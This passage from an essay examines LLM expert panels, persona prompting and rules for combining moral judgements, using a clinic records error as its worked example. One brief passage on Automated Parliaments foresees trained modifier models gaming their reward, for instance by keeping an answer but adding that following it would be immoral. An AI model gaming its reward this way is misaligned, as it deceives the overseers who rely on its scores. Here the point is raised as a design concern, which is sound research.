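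The model didn't always choose its experts well. Do and colleagues hired three undergraduates to rate from 1 to 3 how diverse and helpful the experts were in samples from three of the test sets. ChatGPT's experts averaged 2.51 and Mistral's 2.82. In 27% of ChatGPT's panels, one of the three experts was less helpful than the rest, and in another 11% two were. Undergraduates can tell whether a list of experts suits a question, but they usually can't tell whether a simulated psychologist answers as a real one would.

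None of this shows that panels reach better moral verdicts. The tests measured truthfulness, factual errors, toxic and hurtful language, and how informative and useful an answer was. ChatGPT itself compared the answers for informativeness and usefulness on 528 open-ended questions, and chose the panel's answer about three times in four. An answer on eating meat that covered diet, climate and animal welfare would probably win such a comparison whether or not its conclusion was right.

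The simulated experts also failed to help on multiple-choice questions in college medicine. ChatGPT scored 55% with the plain question and 63% when it reasoned step by step. It scored 28% when it answered as a single expert and 54% with a panel, so the panel only made up for the loss that the personas had caused. The single expert's score is so close to guessing that the persona may have disrupted the format of the answers rather than the model's knowledge.

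### Expert personas on later models

More recent results are similar. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes the modest standard that a persona with expertise relevant to the task should do at least as well as no persona. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert personas failed this standard on MMLU, where every version lowered accuracy and the shortest lowered it least. But long expert personas improved replies in five of the eight categories of a test of open-ended requests, including writing and reasoning, and a "Safety Monitor" persona led the model to refuse harmful requests more often.

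*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without an expert role on a larger scale, using 1,140 questions and 38 roles. It reports only small overall differences, but larger changes in the character of the answers. The expert roles did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. However, models graded the answers, and their grades may favor professional vocabulary.

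These results concern exam knowledge, style and refusals, not moral verdicts. But they suggest that telling a model to be a lawyer makes it write more like a lawyer without improving its knowledge of the law. If so, a panel's value has to come mainly from the differences between its members rather than from their individual expertise.

### ADEPT

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, applied the idea directly to a moral question. The system, called ADEPT (AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), has personas debate a case and then vote. Each persona comes from a text file with eight fields:

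| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | A title, such as "The Deontologist" |
| Principle | The persona's central moral belief |
| Approach | The theory, law or professional guidance behind it |
| Core questions | What the persona typically asks about a case |
| Decision criteria | How it evaluates the options |
| Deliberation style | Its tone and manner of arguing |
| Forbidden moves | Lines of reasoning it should avoid |
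| Citations | Key texts, where there are any |

The forbidden moves keep the personas' positions distinct, but they also limit how much one persona can learn from another. The Deontologist may not treat consequences as decisive, and the Consequentialist may not appeal to rights unless the consequences support them. The Consequentialist, for example, can accept a legal objection only by restating it as a bad consequence.

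The test case concerns a fictional health authority in England that expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel has to recommend one of four rules:

1. Dynamic prognosis: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and allow doctors to move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's score worsens past a set limit.
2. Prognosis with a weighted lottery: rank patients by the same score, and if some tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
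3. One-shot allocation: allocate once by the initial score and never withdraw a ventilator in order to give it to someone else.
4. Priority for essential workers: add a point to the scores of essential workers, and otherwise reassess and withdraw as under the first rule.

Each persona in the debate makes an opening statement, then a rebuttal, and finally votes by secret ballot and gives its reasons. A neutral summariser then writes a one-page report. Every persona ran on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and the program saved every prompt and reply.

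Zohny held two debates with six personas each. A disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist took part in both. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist completed the first panel, and a deontologist and a legal arbiter replaced them in the second. The votes were as follows:

| Rule | Debate 1 | Debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | 2: nurse, consequentialist | 0 |
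| 2. Prognosis with a weighted lottery | 4: disability-rights advocate, Catholic bioethicist, virtue ethicist, care ethicist | 4: disability-rights advocate, legal arbiter, consequentialist, nurse |
| 3. One-shot allocation | 0 | 2: deontologist, virtue ethicist |
| 4. Priority for essential workers | 0 | 0 |

Both panels chose the second rule by four votes to two, but for different reasons. In the first debate, the rule's supporters objected to taking a ventilator from one patient for the sake of another. The Catholic bioethicist thought this came too close to intentional killing, and the care ethicist feared it would damage trust between families and staff. In the second debate, the legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports withdrawal for this purpose. The nurse now stressed that staff should not have to remove a ventilator from a patient who was benefiting. The deontologist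 rejected the second rule because the extra lottery tickets treat people unequally.

The winning rule covers only the ranking and the tie-break, and doesn't mention withdrawal. The personas who praised it for protecting patients already on a ventilator had read that protection into it, and Zohny describes the rule in the same way. Only the third rule clearly contains the protection, as the virtue ethicist pointed out in the second debate. A hospital that adopted the winning rule on the panel's advice would still have to decide whether a ventilator could be withdrawn from a patient already using it, which was the main question in both debates. The rule's lottery also applies only to a tie for the last machine, so in most cases the rule would work like a plain ranking by prognosis.

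The consequentialist's figures are also doubtful. In the first debate, it estimated that the first rule would save roughly six to nine more people than rules without reassessment. In the second, it estimated that the second rule would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%. Among 58 patients, that is about one person at most, so the two estimates can hardly both be right unless they cover very different periods. It then counted lawsuits, staff leaving and lost public trust as harms large enough to reverse its vote. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient". He also found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately.

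### Did the new members change the votes?

Zohny concludes that the perspectives on a panel can materially change its outcome. However, changing them affected only who supported the recommendation and why, not the recommendation or the margin.

Zohny also writes in the abstract that the new membership changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but the vote tables show only three changes. The nurse and the consequentialist moved from the first rule to the second, and the virtue ethicist moved from the second to the third. The disability-rights advocate voted for the second rule both times, for much the same reasons.

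Even for those three, it is hard to tell what caused the change. Each panel appears to have debated only once, with the model's temperature at 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects each word choice, and at this setting the same panel could well vote differently if it debated again. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to show how consistent the outcomes are. By contrast, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* put each of 60 dilemmas to five models three times, at a temperature of zero.

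Two members also changed at once, so we cannot separate the lawyer's influence from the deontologist's from the votes alone. The published transcripts allow a partial check. If the nurse leaned towards the second rule before the lawyer spoke, the lawyer did not persuade her. A better test would be to run each panel many times, replace one member at a time, and compare the differences between panels with the differences between runs of the same panel.

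In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran a similar test, but on clinical decisions. They simulated a hospital department with seven roles, including a radiologist, a neurologist, an anaesthetist and a chair who makes the final decision. The department discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The researchers generated the specialists' reports once and reused them word for word, so that only the instructions to the chair and deputy chair varied. Most of the roles, including the chair, ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model.

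Without a persona, the chair reached the same decision in all three runs in only half of the cases, and the first two runs differed in 40%. If each of ADEPT's four continuing personas changed its vote that often, independently of the others, at least three would switch between two runs of the same panel about 18% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the model and the task were different, but it shows that three changed votes are weak evidence that the new members caused the changes.

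Bai and colleagues also found that a persona can have a large effect. The chair decided to operate at once in 57% of runs without a persona, in 93% with an autocratic one and in 2% with an avoidant one. The pattern held with a second model and with reworded prompts. These personas included explicit rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly or seeking more evidence, so part of the effect came from the model following instructions. But descriptions of character alone produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. The chair still intended surgery in nearly every case, so the personas mainly affected when it would happen.

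The two strong personas also made the chair look more reliable. All three runs gave the same answer in 85% of cases under the autocratic chair and 90% under the avoidant one. But if a chair nearly always chooses the same option, its runs will usually match whatever the case, so chance alone would have produced agreement in 81% and 86% of cases. A developer who reran an ethics panel and got the same verdict each time could easily mistake a bias in one persona for a well-founded answer.

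ADEPT's two matching recommendations have the same weakness. Zohny notes that o3 may lean towards options that seem fair or uncontroversial, whichever personas it adopts. If so, the second panel's agreement with the first adds little support for the rule.

### Panels of professions and panels of outlooks

In ADEPT's panel, the nurse and the lawyer represent occupations, while the consequentialist and the deontologist represent moral theories. Systems from 2026 come close to a panel of named professions judging moral cases, but each differs from it. Bai and colleagues' department has members from named professions, but they judge when to operate. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system that assembles a new panel of specialists for each patient, also to make clinical predictions. It warns readers not to confuse clear, well-argued specialist votes with clinical validity. In *AGORA*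 (2026), agents with assigned roles criticise, revise and vote on public transport plans. The aim is to see how sensitive the result is to the set-up, not to predict what real participants would do.

In Seo and colleagues' classroom discussions of ethics, a student of social welfare speaks for care ethics, a philosophy student for duty, and an engineering student for pragmatism. Because each field is paired with one ethical view, readers can't tell whether the engineering student's opinion reflects engineering or pragmatism, and a real engineer may well believe in strict duties.

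Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, divide the work by stage of reasoning instead. One agent forms a first judgement and checks it against moral principles, a second explores alternatives and scores the reasons for and against, a third decides whether one candidate has enough support, and a fourth reviews the result. The system uses five models from different companies. They regard a single model that weighs its own alternatives as one perspective imitating several. They compared four versions of the system over 500 runs each, and the versions with several models scored higher for how well they justified their advice. However, the system's own models gave the scores, and Kim and Ahn accept that the scores do not show whether the advice was right.

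In an earlier study of the same 20-step procedure, five human experts rated 25 of the procedure's outputs. They came from practical ethics and pastoral care, clinical psychology, medicine, computer engineering and law, and they gave the final moral judgements an average of 3.85 out of 5. The study did not compare these outputs with answers to a plain question, so the experts might have rated ordinary answers from the same models just as highly.

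*Ethical Assessment in Smart City Decision-making*, by Migliarini, Memon and Autili, also describes an ensemble of different models, which audits automated decisions in cities. Each model simulates a distinct "normative stance", or moral outlook. In the paper's example, a traffic system in Bologna extends a green light for an ambulance of medium urgency, which makes a 71-year-old pedestrian with limited mobility wait 12 seconds longer. GPT-4o and Claude judged this acceptable, but LLaMA-3 and Gemma did not, so the system labelled the decision ambiguous and referred it to a person.

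The example does not match the description, because it shows one prompt for all four models, with the same four criteria and no assigned stance. Any difference in outlook must come from how the companies trained them. The prompt also includes the claim that the traffic system "prioritizes performance over precaution", which invites a critical answer. According to the example's own analysis, rewording the scenario changed the answers, so the even split may reflect the wording as much as a real moral conflict. Migliarini and colleagues report no figures on how often such splits occur or whether they identify the hard cases. Referring a tie to a person is still sensible, because a two-to-two vote gives no reason to prefer either side.

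### Three experts at the clinic

Suppose the clinic manager asks a language model to simulate a panel of a bioethicist, a health lawyer and a patient advocate. The bioethicist would write to everyone whose file may have been wrong, because they are entitled to know. The lawyer agrees but adds that each misplaced note also put one patient's medical information into another patient's file, so the clinic may have breached the confidentiality of the people the notes belonged to and may have to tell them. The advocate wants a letter to every patient, because nobody outside the clinic can be sure it has identified the right files.

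Under the seven subtasks, the agreed point would be to write to those whose files may have been wrong. Whether to write to everyone would be a conflict for the model to resolve, and the breach of confidentiality would be included as a unique point. That point alone might justify the panel, because a model that thought of the error only as a danger to treatment could list every patient and still overlook the breach.

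However, all three experts start from what the clinic owes its patients, so they hardly discuss the problems a letter could cause. If the manager replaced the bioethicist with a family doctor and the advocate with the person who runs the appointments desk, the panel would instead ask how to correct the error with the least disruption. The family doctor would warn that patients might stop trusting correct allergy notes, and the appointments manager would warn that some patients would be unable to get through on the phone. This panel might well recommend contacting only people with a recorded severe allergy. Although the facts are the same, the manager would have decided much of the outcome by choosing the experts.

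In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about ADEPT, Zohny writes that the choice of personas "drives everything" and asks who should decide whether a persona is representative. Zohny wants such a panel to map a disagreement, showing where values conflict and which arguments are decisive, rather than give the final answer. The evidence from two debates fits this more modest role better than the role of judge that the second view gives the panel.

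The two clinic panels would still help the manager if she used them this way. She could see that the advice to write to everyone depends on having the advocate on the panel, and that the appointments desk needs a plan whichever letter goes out. She could also ask a real lawyer about the breach of confidentiality before she sends any letters.

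## Third view: an explicit rule should combine the opinions

The results of listing parties or consulting a panel of experts still have to be weighed. In Narration-of-Thought, the model weighs them in its last section, and in Multi-expert Prompting, it does so while resolving the experts' conflicts. Supporters of the third view want the developer to decide beforehand how to weigh them, by writing an aggregation rule. A model or a person supplies the inputs, and the rule determines the verdict by arithmetic.

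The best argument for an explicit rule is that a model told to "weigh everything" uses a rule anyway. To recommend anything at the clinic, it has to give some weight to a missed allergy and some to the blame a staff member might face. Nobody can see those weights, they may change between runs, and the model's written reasons may not reflect them. A stated rule gives the same verdict for the same inputs. The developer can test it on invented cases before anyone relies on it, and a patients' group that dislikes a result can point to the number it rejects.

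An explicit rule answers part of Mepham and colleagues' complaint that adding up the cells of an ethical matrix misuses it. They are right that the cells don't carry equal weight, but a rule can weight them unequally, or exclude any option that breaks the law, whatever its score. Someone who refuses to add up the cells will still weigh them when deciding. The harder problem is that sensible rules can lead to different decisions.

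### Combining interests

Suppose the manager scores each of her three options from 0 to 10 for the patients, for the clerk who carried out the transfer, and for the clinic as an organisation. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Patients | Clerk | Clinic | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone | 8 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 2 | **112** |
| Tell those whose files may have been wrong | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | **4** | 100 |
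| Tell no one | 1 | 10 | 8 | **19** | 1 | 80 |

Each rule picks a different option. The sum, or utilitarian rule, picks silence. The worst-off rule, which economists call maximin, looks only at the lowest score each option gives to any party, and picks the limited letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits John Rawls with getting economists to take some notice of maximin, though his own principle concerned what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and not wellbeing. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores, so one very low score counts heavily against an option. It picks telling everyone.

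The table shows how much depends on the rule for combining opinions, which Skin-in-the-Game's prompts leave out. When the scores are added, silence wins because the clerk gains so much from it. If one point for the clerk counts for less than three quarters of a point for the others, telling everyone wins instead. Two people who disagree about the letter can therefore argue about a precise question, whether the clerk's relief deserves that much weight.

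No weighting of the sum can select the limited letter. A lottery that tells everyone with a probability of 60% and no one with a probability of 40% would give the patients 5.2, the clerk 5.2 and the clinic 7.4 on average, which is better for all three than the limited letter's 5, 4 and 5. The lottery's total is an average of the totals for telling everyone and telling no one, so at least one of those two options must have a higher total than the limited letter, whatever the weights. A developer who chooses a weighted sum has therefore ruled out some compromises before looking at a case, perhaps without noticing.

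### Adding a party or listing one twice

The manager might now remember the clinic's future patients, and score them 9 if she tells everyone, 6 if she sends the limited letter and 2 if she stays silent. The model might also list the clerk twice, as "the records clerk" and as "administrative staff".

| Parties on the list | Sum picks | Worst-off rule picks | Nash product picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, clerk, clinic | No one | Some | Everyone |
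| The same, with future patients | Everyone | Some | Everyone |
| The same, with future patients and the clerk listed twice | No one | Some | Some |

With future patients included, the sum rule gives totals of 26 for telling everyone, 20 for the limited letter and 21 for silence. The clerk's second entry changes them to 28, 24 and 31. Adding the future patients corrected an omission, so it should be able to change the verdict. The second change is a slip in wording that adds nobody to the case, but the rule counts it in the same way.

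The Nash product has the same weakness. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the Nash rule belongs to the generalized utilitarian family surveyed by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999). Rules in this family transform each party's score and add the results, so a duplicated party counts twice. Duplicates don't affect the worst-off rule, because repeating a score cannot change the lowest score. However, one new party with a very low score can still decide the outcome.

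Weighting each entry by the number of people it represents would deal with duplicates, provided the model notices that two names refer to the same person. But three hundred patients would then outweigh the clerk almost regardless of the scores. The clinic is also hard to weight, because it is not a person and much of what is good for it is good for its patients and staff, whom the table already counts.

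### Can the scores be compared between people?

Adding points makes sense only if one point means the same for the clerk as for a patient. The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to the neoclassical economics of his time. If he was right, the totals of 17, 14 and 19 are meaningless.

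The three rules need different kinds of comparison. The sum needs a common unit, but each party's scale can start anywhere, because adding five points to all the clerk's scores raises every option's total by five. The worst-off rule needs to compare levels. The same five-point change would raise the lowest score for telling everyone to 7, and the rule would pick that option instead.

The Nash product needs no common unit, which makes it attractive to anyone who shares Arrow's doubts. Doubling all the clerk's scores doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. However, the rule needs a meaningful zero for each party. Adding one point to each of the patients' scores leaves their preferences unchanged but changes the products to 126, 120 and 160, so silence wins. In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. The clinic case has no obvious equivalent,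 because silence, which might seem the natural fallback, is itself one of the options.

Arrow's position is hard to accept outside economics. Most people would readily say that an allergic reaction is worse for a patient than an awkward week is for a clerk, and such a rough comparison may be enough if the verdict stays the same under every plausible rescaling. When one model fills in the whole table, it at least applies one scale throughout, like a teacher marking a pile of essays. But the scale is the model's own, so the explicit rule has moved part of the hidden weighing into the scores.

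### Combining opinions

Since experts' opinions are evidence, a rule for combining them should make good use of that evidence. Suppose three simulated experts give probabilities of 0.99, 0.4 and 0.4 that telling the affected patients is right. Four rules are common:

- A majority vote turns each opinion into a yes or a no, here by asking whether it is above one half, and counts them.
- The median takes the middle value.
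- Linear pooling takes an average, with or without weights.
- Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for yes and of those for no, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1.

For a yes-or-no question and weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the logarithmic pool is:

p = ∏ pᵢ^wᵢ / ( ∏ pᵢ^wᵢ + ∏ (1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ )

| Rule | Result | Tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | One yes, two noes | No |
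| Median | 0.40 | No |
| Linear pool | 0.60 | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.78 | Yes |

The logarithmic pool gives a higher result because it takes the geometric mean of the three odds. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which is strong evidence, while 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, which is weak evidence the other way. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* explains the method as averaging the experts' evidence.

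Giving the confident expert this much influence is sensible if that expert has seen something the others missed, such as a report that a former patient had a reaction, but dangerous if the expert is overconfident. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the logarithmic pool from 0.78 to 0.88 but barely moves the linear one. If one expert says 1, the logarithmic pool is 1 whatever the others say, unless another says 0, in which case the formula is undefined. A language model can produce "99%" as easily as "90%", so a developer would probably want to cap the probabilities before pooling them this way.

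Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not epistemically, as the best way to use their evidence. To make the best use of evidence, they favour geometric pooling (also called logarithmic pooling) when the experts rely on the same information, and multiplicative pooling when each has private information. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the evidence instead of averaging it. Starting from even odds, it would give 0.98 in the clinic example.

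Personas that run on one model and read one prompt have little private information, so the multiplicative rule would count much of the same evidence three times. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of these methods, also covers pooling through imprecise probabilities, which can keep a range. The manager gets no verdict from a range of 0.4 to 0.99, but she learns more about the panel from it than from 0.60.

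These numbers don't measure how bad a mistake would be. If wrongly staying silent would be far worse than sending an unnecessary letter, the manager might reasonably write to the patients at a probability of 0.3. Setting the threshold for the pooled probability at one half means assuming that the two mistakes are equally serious.

### When the panel contradicts itself

Experts give reasons as well as verdicts, and combining both can go wrong even when every expert reasons perfectly. Suppose they all agree that the clinic should tell the affected patients if and only if two premises hold: the patients have a material interest in knowing, and telling them does no more harm than it prevents.

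| Expert | Material interest? | No greater harm? | Tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Family doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Records specialist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The doctor thinks the letter would lead patients to distrust correct allergy notes. The records specialist thinks the letter would be harmless but pointless, because the files are now correct. Each participant's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox.

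The clinic writes to the patients under a premise-based procedure, which takes votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, but not under a conclusion-based procedure, which takes a vote only on the conclusion. The two procedures can disagree even when the vote on the conclusion is unanimous. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so every premise has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers reject giving up the pay rise.

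Multi-expert Prompting could have this problem. Its first subtask collects the points on which more than half of the experts agree. In the clinic case, those points would be that the patients have a material interest, that telling them does no greater harm, and that the clinic should not tell them. The model would have to drop one, and the subtasks don't specify which.

List and Pettit prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They place three conditions on the rule:

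- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap judgements with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

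No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee rational group judgements. "Rational" here means that the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, but not both, and accepts whatever logically follows from its other judgements.

A developer therefore has to give something up. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, since it treats the premises differently from the conclusion, and letting one person decide gives up anonymity. A third option is to require more than a bare majority and accept that some questions will stay open. With k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees that the group never contradicts itself. The clinic example has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two thirds, which for three experts means all of them. The panel returns no verdict because the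 experts don't agree unanimously on any of the propositions.

The remaining practical option is to hope that the experts' disagreements follow a simple pattern. Majority voting is safe if the experts can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of experts, the majority then always shares the views of the person in the middle. The clinic's experts almost fit this pattern. With the doctor on the left, the bioethicist in the middle and the records specialist on the right, both premises split the line this way. But only the bioethicist accepts the conclusion, so the experts who reject it are on both sides.

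Premise-based voting is useful for a system that gives advice because the reasons the system reports support its verdict. But someone has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. The family doctor might be surer that the letter is a mistake than of any general claim about interests. The manager could also split "no greater harm" into separate claims about worry, distrust and blocked phone lines, which could change the result even if nobody changed their mind.

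Using probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the bioethicist gives 0.9 for both premises, the other experts each give 0.9 for the premise they accept and 0.2 for the one they reject, and everyone treats the premises as independent. The average is 0.67 for each premise and 0.39 for both together. These numbers are consistent with each other, but the paradox returns if the system rounds each one to a yes or a no. Dietrich and List have studied a premise-based form of opinion pooling and found that some assumptions lead to linear pooling on the premises.

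### Combining moral theories

Sometimes the experts agree on the facts and on who has what at stake, but still disagree because they hold different moral theories. Philosophers call the single-person version of this problem moral uncertainty, in which someone must decide what to do without being sure which theory is right. Bostrom (2009) offered the metaphor of a parliament in which the theories have delegates. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it into a more definite proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

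Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. Her credences, meaning her degrees of belief in each theory, are as follows:

| Theory | Credence | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of humans and other vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

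If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would eat the pork pie. The result of this rule depends on how she divides up the theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism becomes the favourite because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Kira could instead pick the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. Splitting a theory doesn't change the result of this second rule, but the rule ignores how wrong the alternatives are under each theory.

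A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results. This takes account of the stakes, so the curry would probably win, since the theories that object to the other dishes object strongly. But the rule requires the theories to score options on a common scale, and nobody has found an accepted way to construct one. Suppose the clinic manager has 80% credence in a theory on which silence is better by 2 points and 20% in one on which it is worse by 10. Silence comes out 0.4 points behind. If the second theory's 10 should have been 5, silence comes out 0.6 points ahead. Nothing in either theory determines which number is right.

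This resembles the problem of comparing people, but it is probably worse, because a patient and a clerk both feel fear and relief, while an absolute ban and a sum of welfare have little in common. The method also risks fanaticism, since a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could determine Kira's decisions even if she gives it almost no credence. One proposed remedy is to rescale the theories so that their scores have equal variance, but this can violate other principles of rational choice.

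In the moral parliament, credence alone determines how many delegates each theory has, so a theory doesn't get more delegates if it implies that every choice has high stakes. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This belief gives them a reason to bargain even with small groups of delegates. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord can assume that the delegates never learn this because the delegates are imaginary.

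Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry because none of the delegates strongly objects to it, but it is hard to see how a vote on dinner alone would produce that result. The vertebrate-welfare and human-welfare delegates both prefer linguine to curry, and the all-animals party, with ten seats, has nothing to offer them. If the anti-pork delegates, who are indifferent, vote with it, pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. For curry to win, the delegates seem to need a second issue on which to trade votes. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, but someone then has to guess how the bargaining would go, which makes the rule much less explicit.

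Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the parliament is so underspecified that its behaviour is largely indeterminate. They examine a version that replaces the imagined debate with Nash's bargaining solution, which applies the Nash product from the clinic table to theories instead of people. This makes the result calculable but again raises the question of where to set the zero point.

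Newberry and Ord's best argument for a parliament is that it can settle on a compromise acceptable under two conflicting moral theories. When one option is excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on the other, and a second option is the reverse, a weighted sum tends to select one of these extremes, for the same reason that it can never select the limited letter at the clinic.

A parliament's decisions can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first most prefers that the clinic tell everyone, then some people, then no one. The second ranks the options as some, no one, everyone, and the third as no one, everyone, some. In pairwise votes, telling everyone beats telling some, telling some beats telling no one, and telling no one beats telling everyone, each by two to one. A parliament that takes decisions separately can also make a series of choices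 that every theory considers worse than some other series. Newberry and Ord accept that a single vote on all of life's decisions would solve this, but that nobody could carry out such a vote.

### Automated Parliaments

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a version for language models called an Automated Parliament. Each delegate represents a theory and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer to the question, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the theory. Every answer passes through every other delegate's modifier in turn, and the evaluators then score the final versions. The system weights each score by the credence in that evaluator's theory, adds up the weighted scores for each answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.

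Training would reward a modifier for answers that score well with all the evaluators, with a bonus for producing the winning version. The modifier would get the bonus only if its own evaluator also scored the answer highly enough, so that it couldn't earn the bonus by abandoning its theory. Ouwerx and colleagues foresee other ways to game the reward, such as keeping the original answer but adding that following it would be immoral.

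The final step departs from the moral parliament that inspired it. It adds up the theories' scores weighted by credence, as in maximising expected choiceworthiness, so it needs the common scale that Newberry and Ord wanted to avoid. Restricting every theory to scores between 0 and 1 limits how much a theory with extreme stakes can sway the result, but it also assumes that a score of 0.3 means the same for a deontologist as for a utilitarian.

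Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 short moral questions with answers that people had scored for fit with deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The chatbots then scored 20 new answers on all three theories. For comparison, the same chatbots gave each answer a single score without seeing any examples. The error is the sum of squared differences from the human scores.

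| Chatbot | One score, no examples | Three scores, with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The average reduction is 57.3%, but the comparison was unfair to the single score. One number cannot match three different targets, and on these 20 answers even the best possible single scores would have an error of about 2.77. Claude's improvement, 1.62, is smaller than that error. The other two chatbots improved by more than 2.77, though the examples may explain why. The human scores are also rough. Two of the 40 examples have nearly the same question about breaking a promise and the same answer, but their virtue-ethics scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The experiment shows that chatbots can roughly imitate one set of human scores for three theories, but it did not test whether delegates compromise or whether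 their compromises are any good.

### Learning the weights

All these rules need weights, but a developer may not know which models should get the most weight. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate the weights from the models' own answers. They took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o-mini shorten each one. Several models then scored the narrator's conduct from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

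The method assumes that, under each theory, each act is really either acceptable or not, and that the models' scores are noisy signs of which. For acts that are acceptable, a given model's scores follow a bell curve with its own mean and spread, cut off at 0 and 1. For acts that are not, they follow another. The problem is circular, because estimating the curves requires knowing which acts are acceptable, and working that out requires the curves. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique, deals with this by alternating between the two:

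1. Start with the guess that every model averages 0.8 on acceptable acts and 0.2 on unacceptable ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Use the current curves to calculate the probability γ that each act is acceptable under each theory.
3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate the curves. An act with γ = 0.9 counts 90% towards a model's "acceptable" curve and 10% towards its other one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no parameter changes by more than a millionth, or for at most 1,000 rounds.
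5. Label an act acceptable if γ is above 0.5.

With even odds at the start, the calculation in step 2 is:

γ = ∏ f₁ₘ(aₘ) / ( ∏ f₁ₘ(aₘ) + ∏ f₀ₘ(aₘ) )

Here aₘ is the score from model m, and f₁ₘ and f₀ₘ are the heights of its two curves at that score. A model whose curves lie far apart has more influence, because its scores better separate acceptable acts from the rest. In the final estimates, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66 on acts labelled acceptable and 0.42 on the rest, while Llama-2 13B, a small open model from Meta, averaged 0.53 and 0.40. If GPT-4o-mini gives an act 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.4, the plain average is 0.5, but γ is about 0.58 because GPT-4o-mini has more influence.

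Yuan and colleagues report each model's agreement with the combined labels as an F1 score from 0 to 100. The score combines the share of the model's "acceptable" labels that match the consensus and the share of the consensus's "acceptable" labels that the model also gives.

| Model | Justice | Virtue | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89 | 83 | 79 | 78 | 82 |
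| Claude 3 Haiku | 76 | 68 | 75 | 78 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 | 77 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama-2 13B | 75 | 63 | 38 | 42 | 45 |

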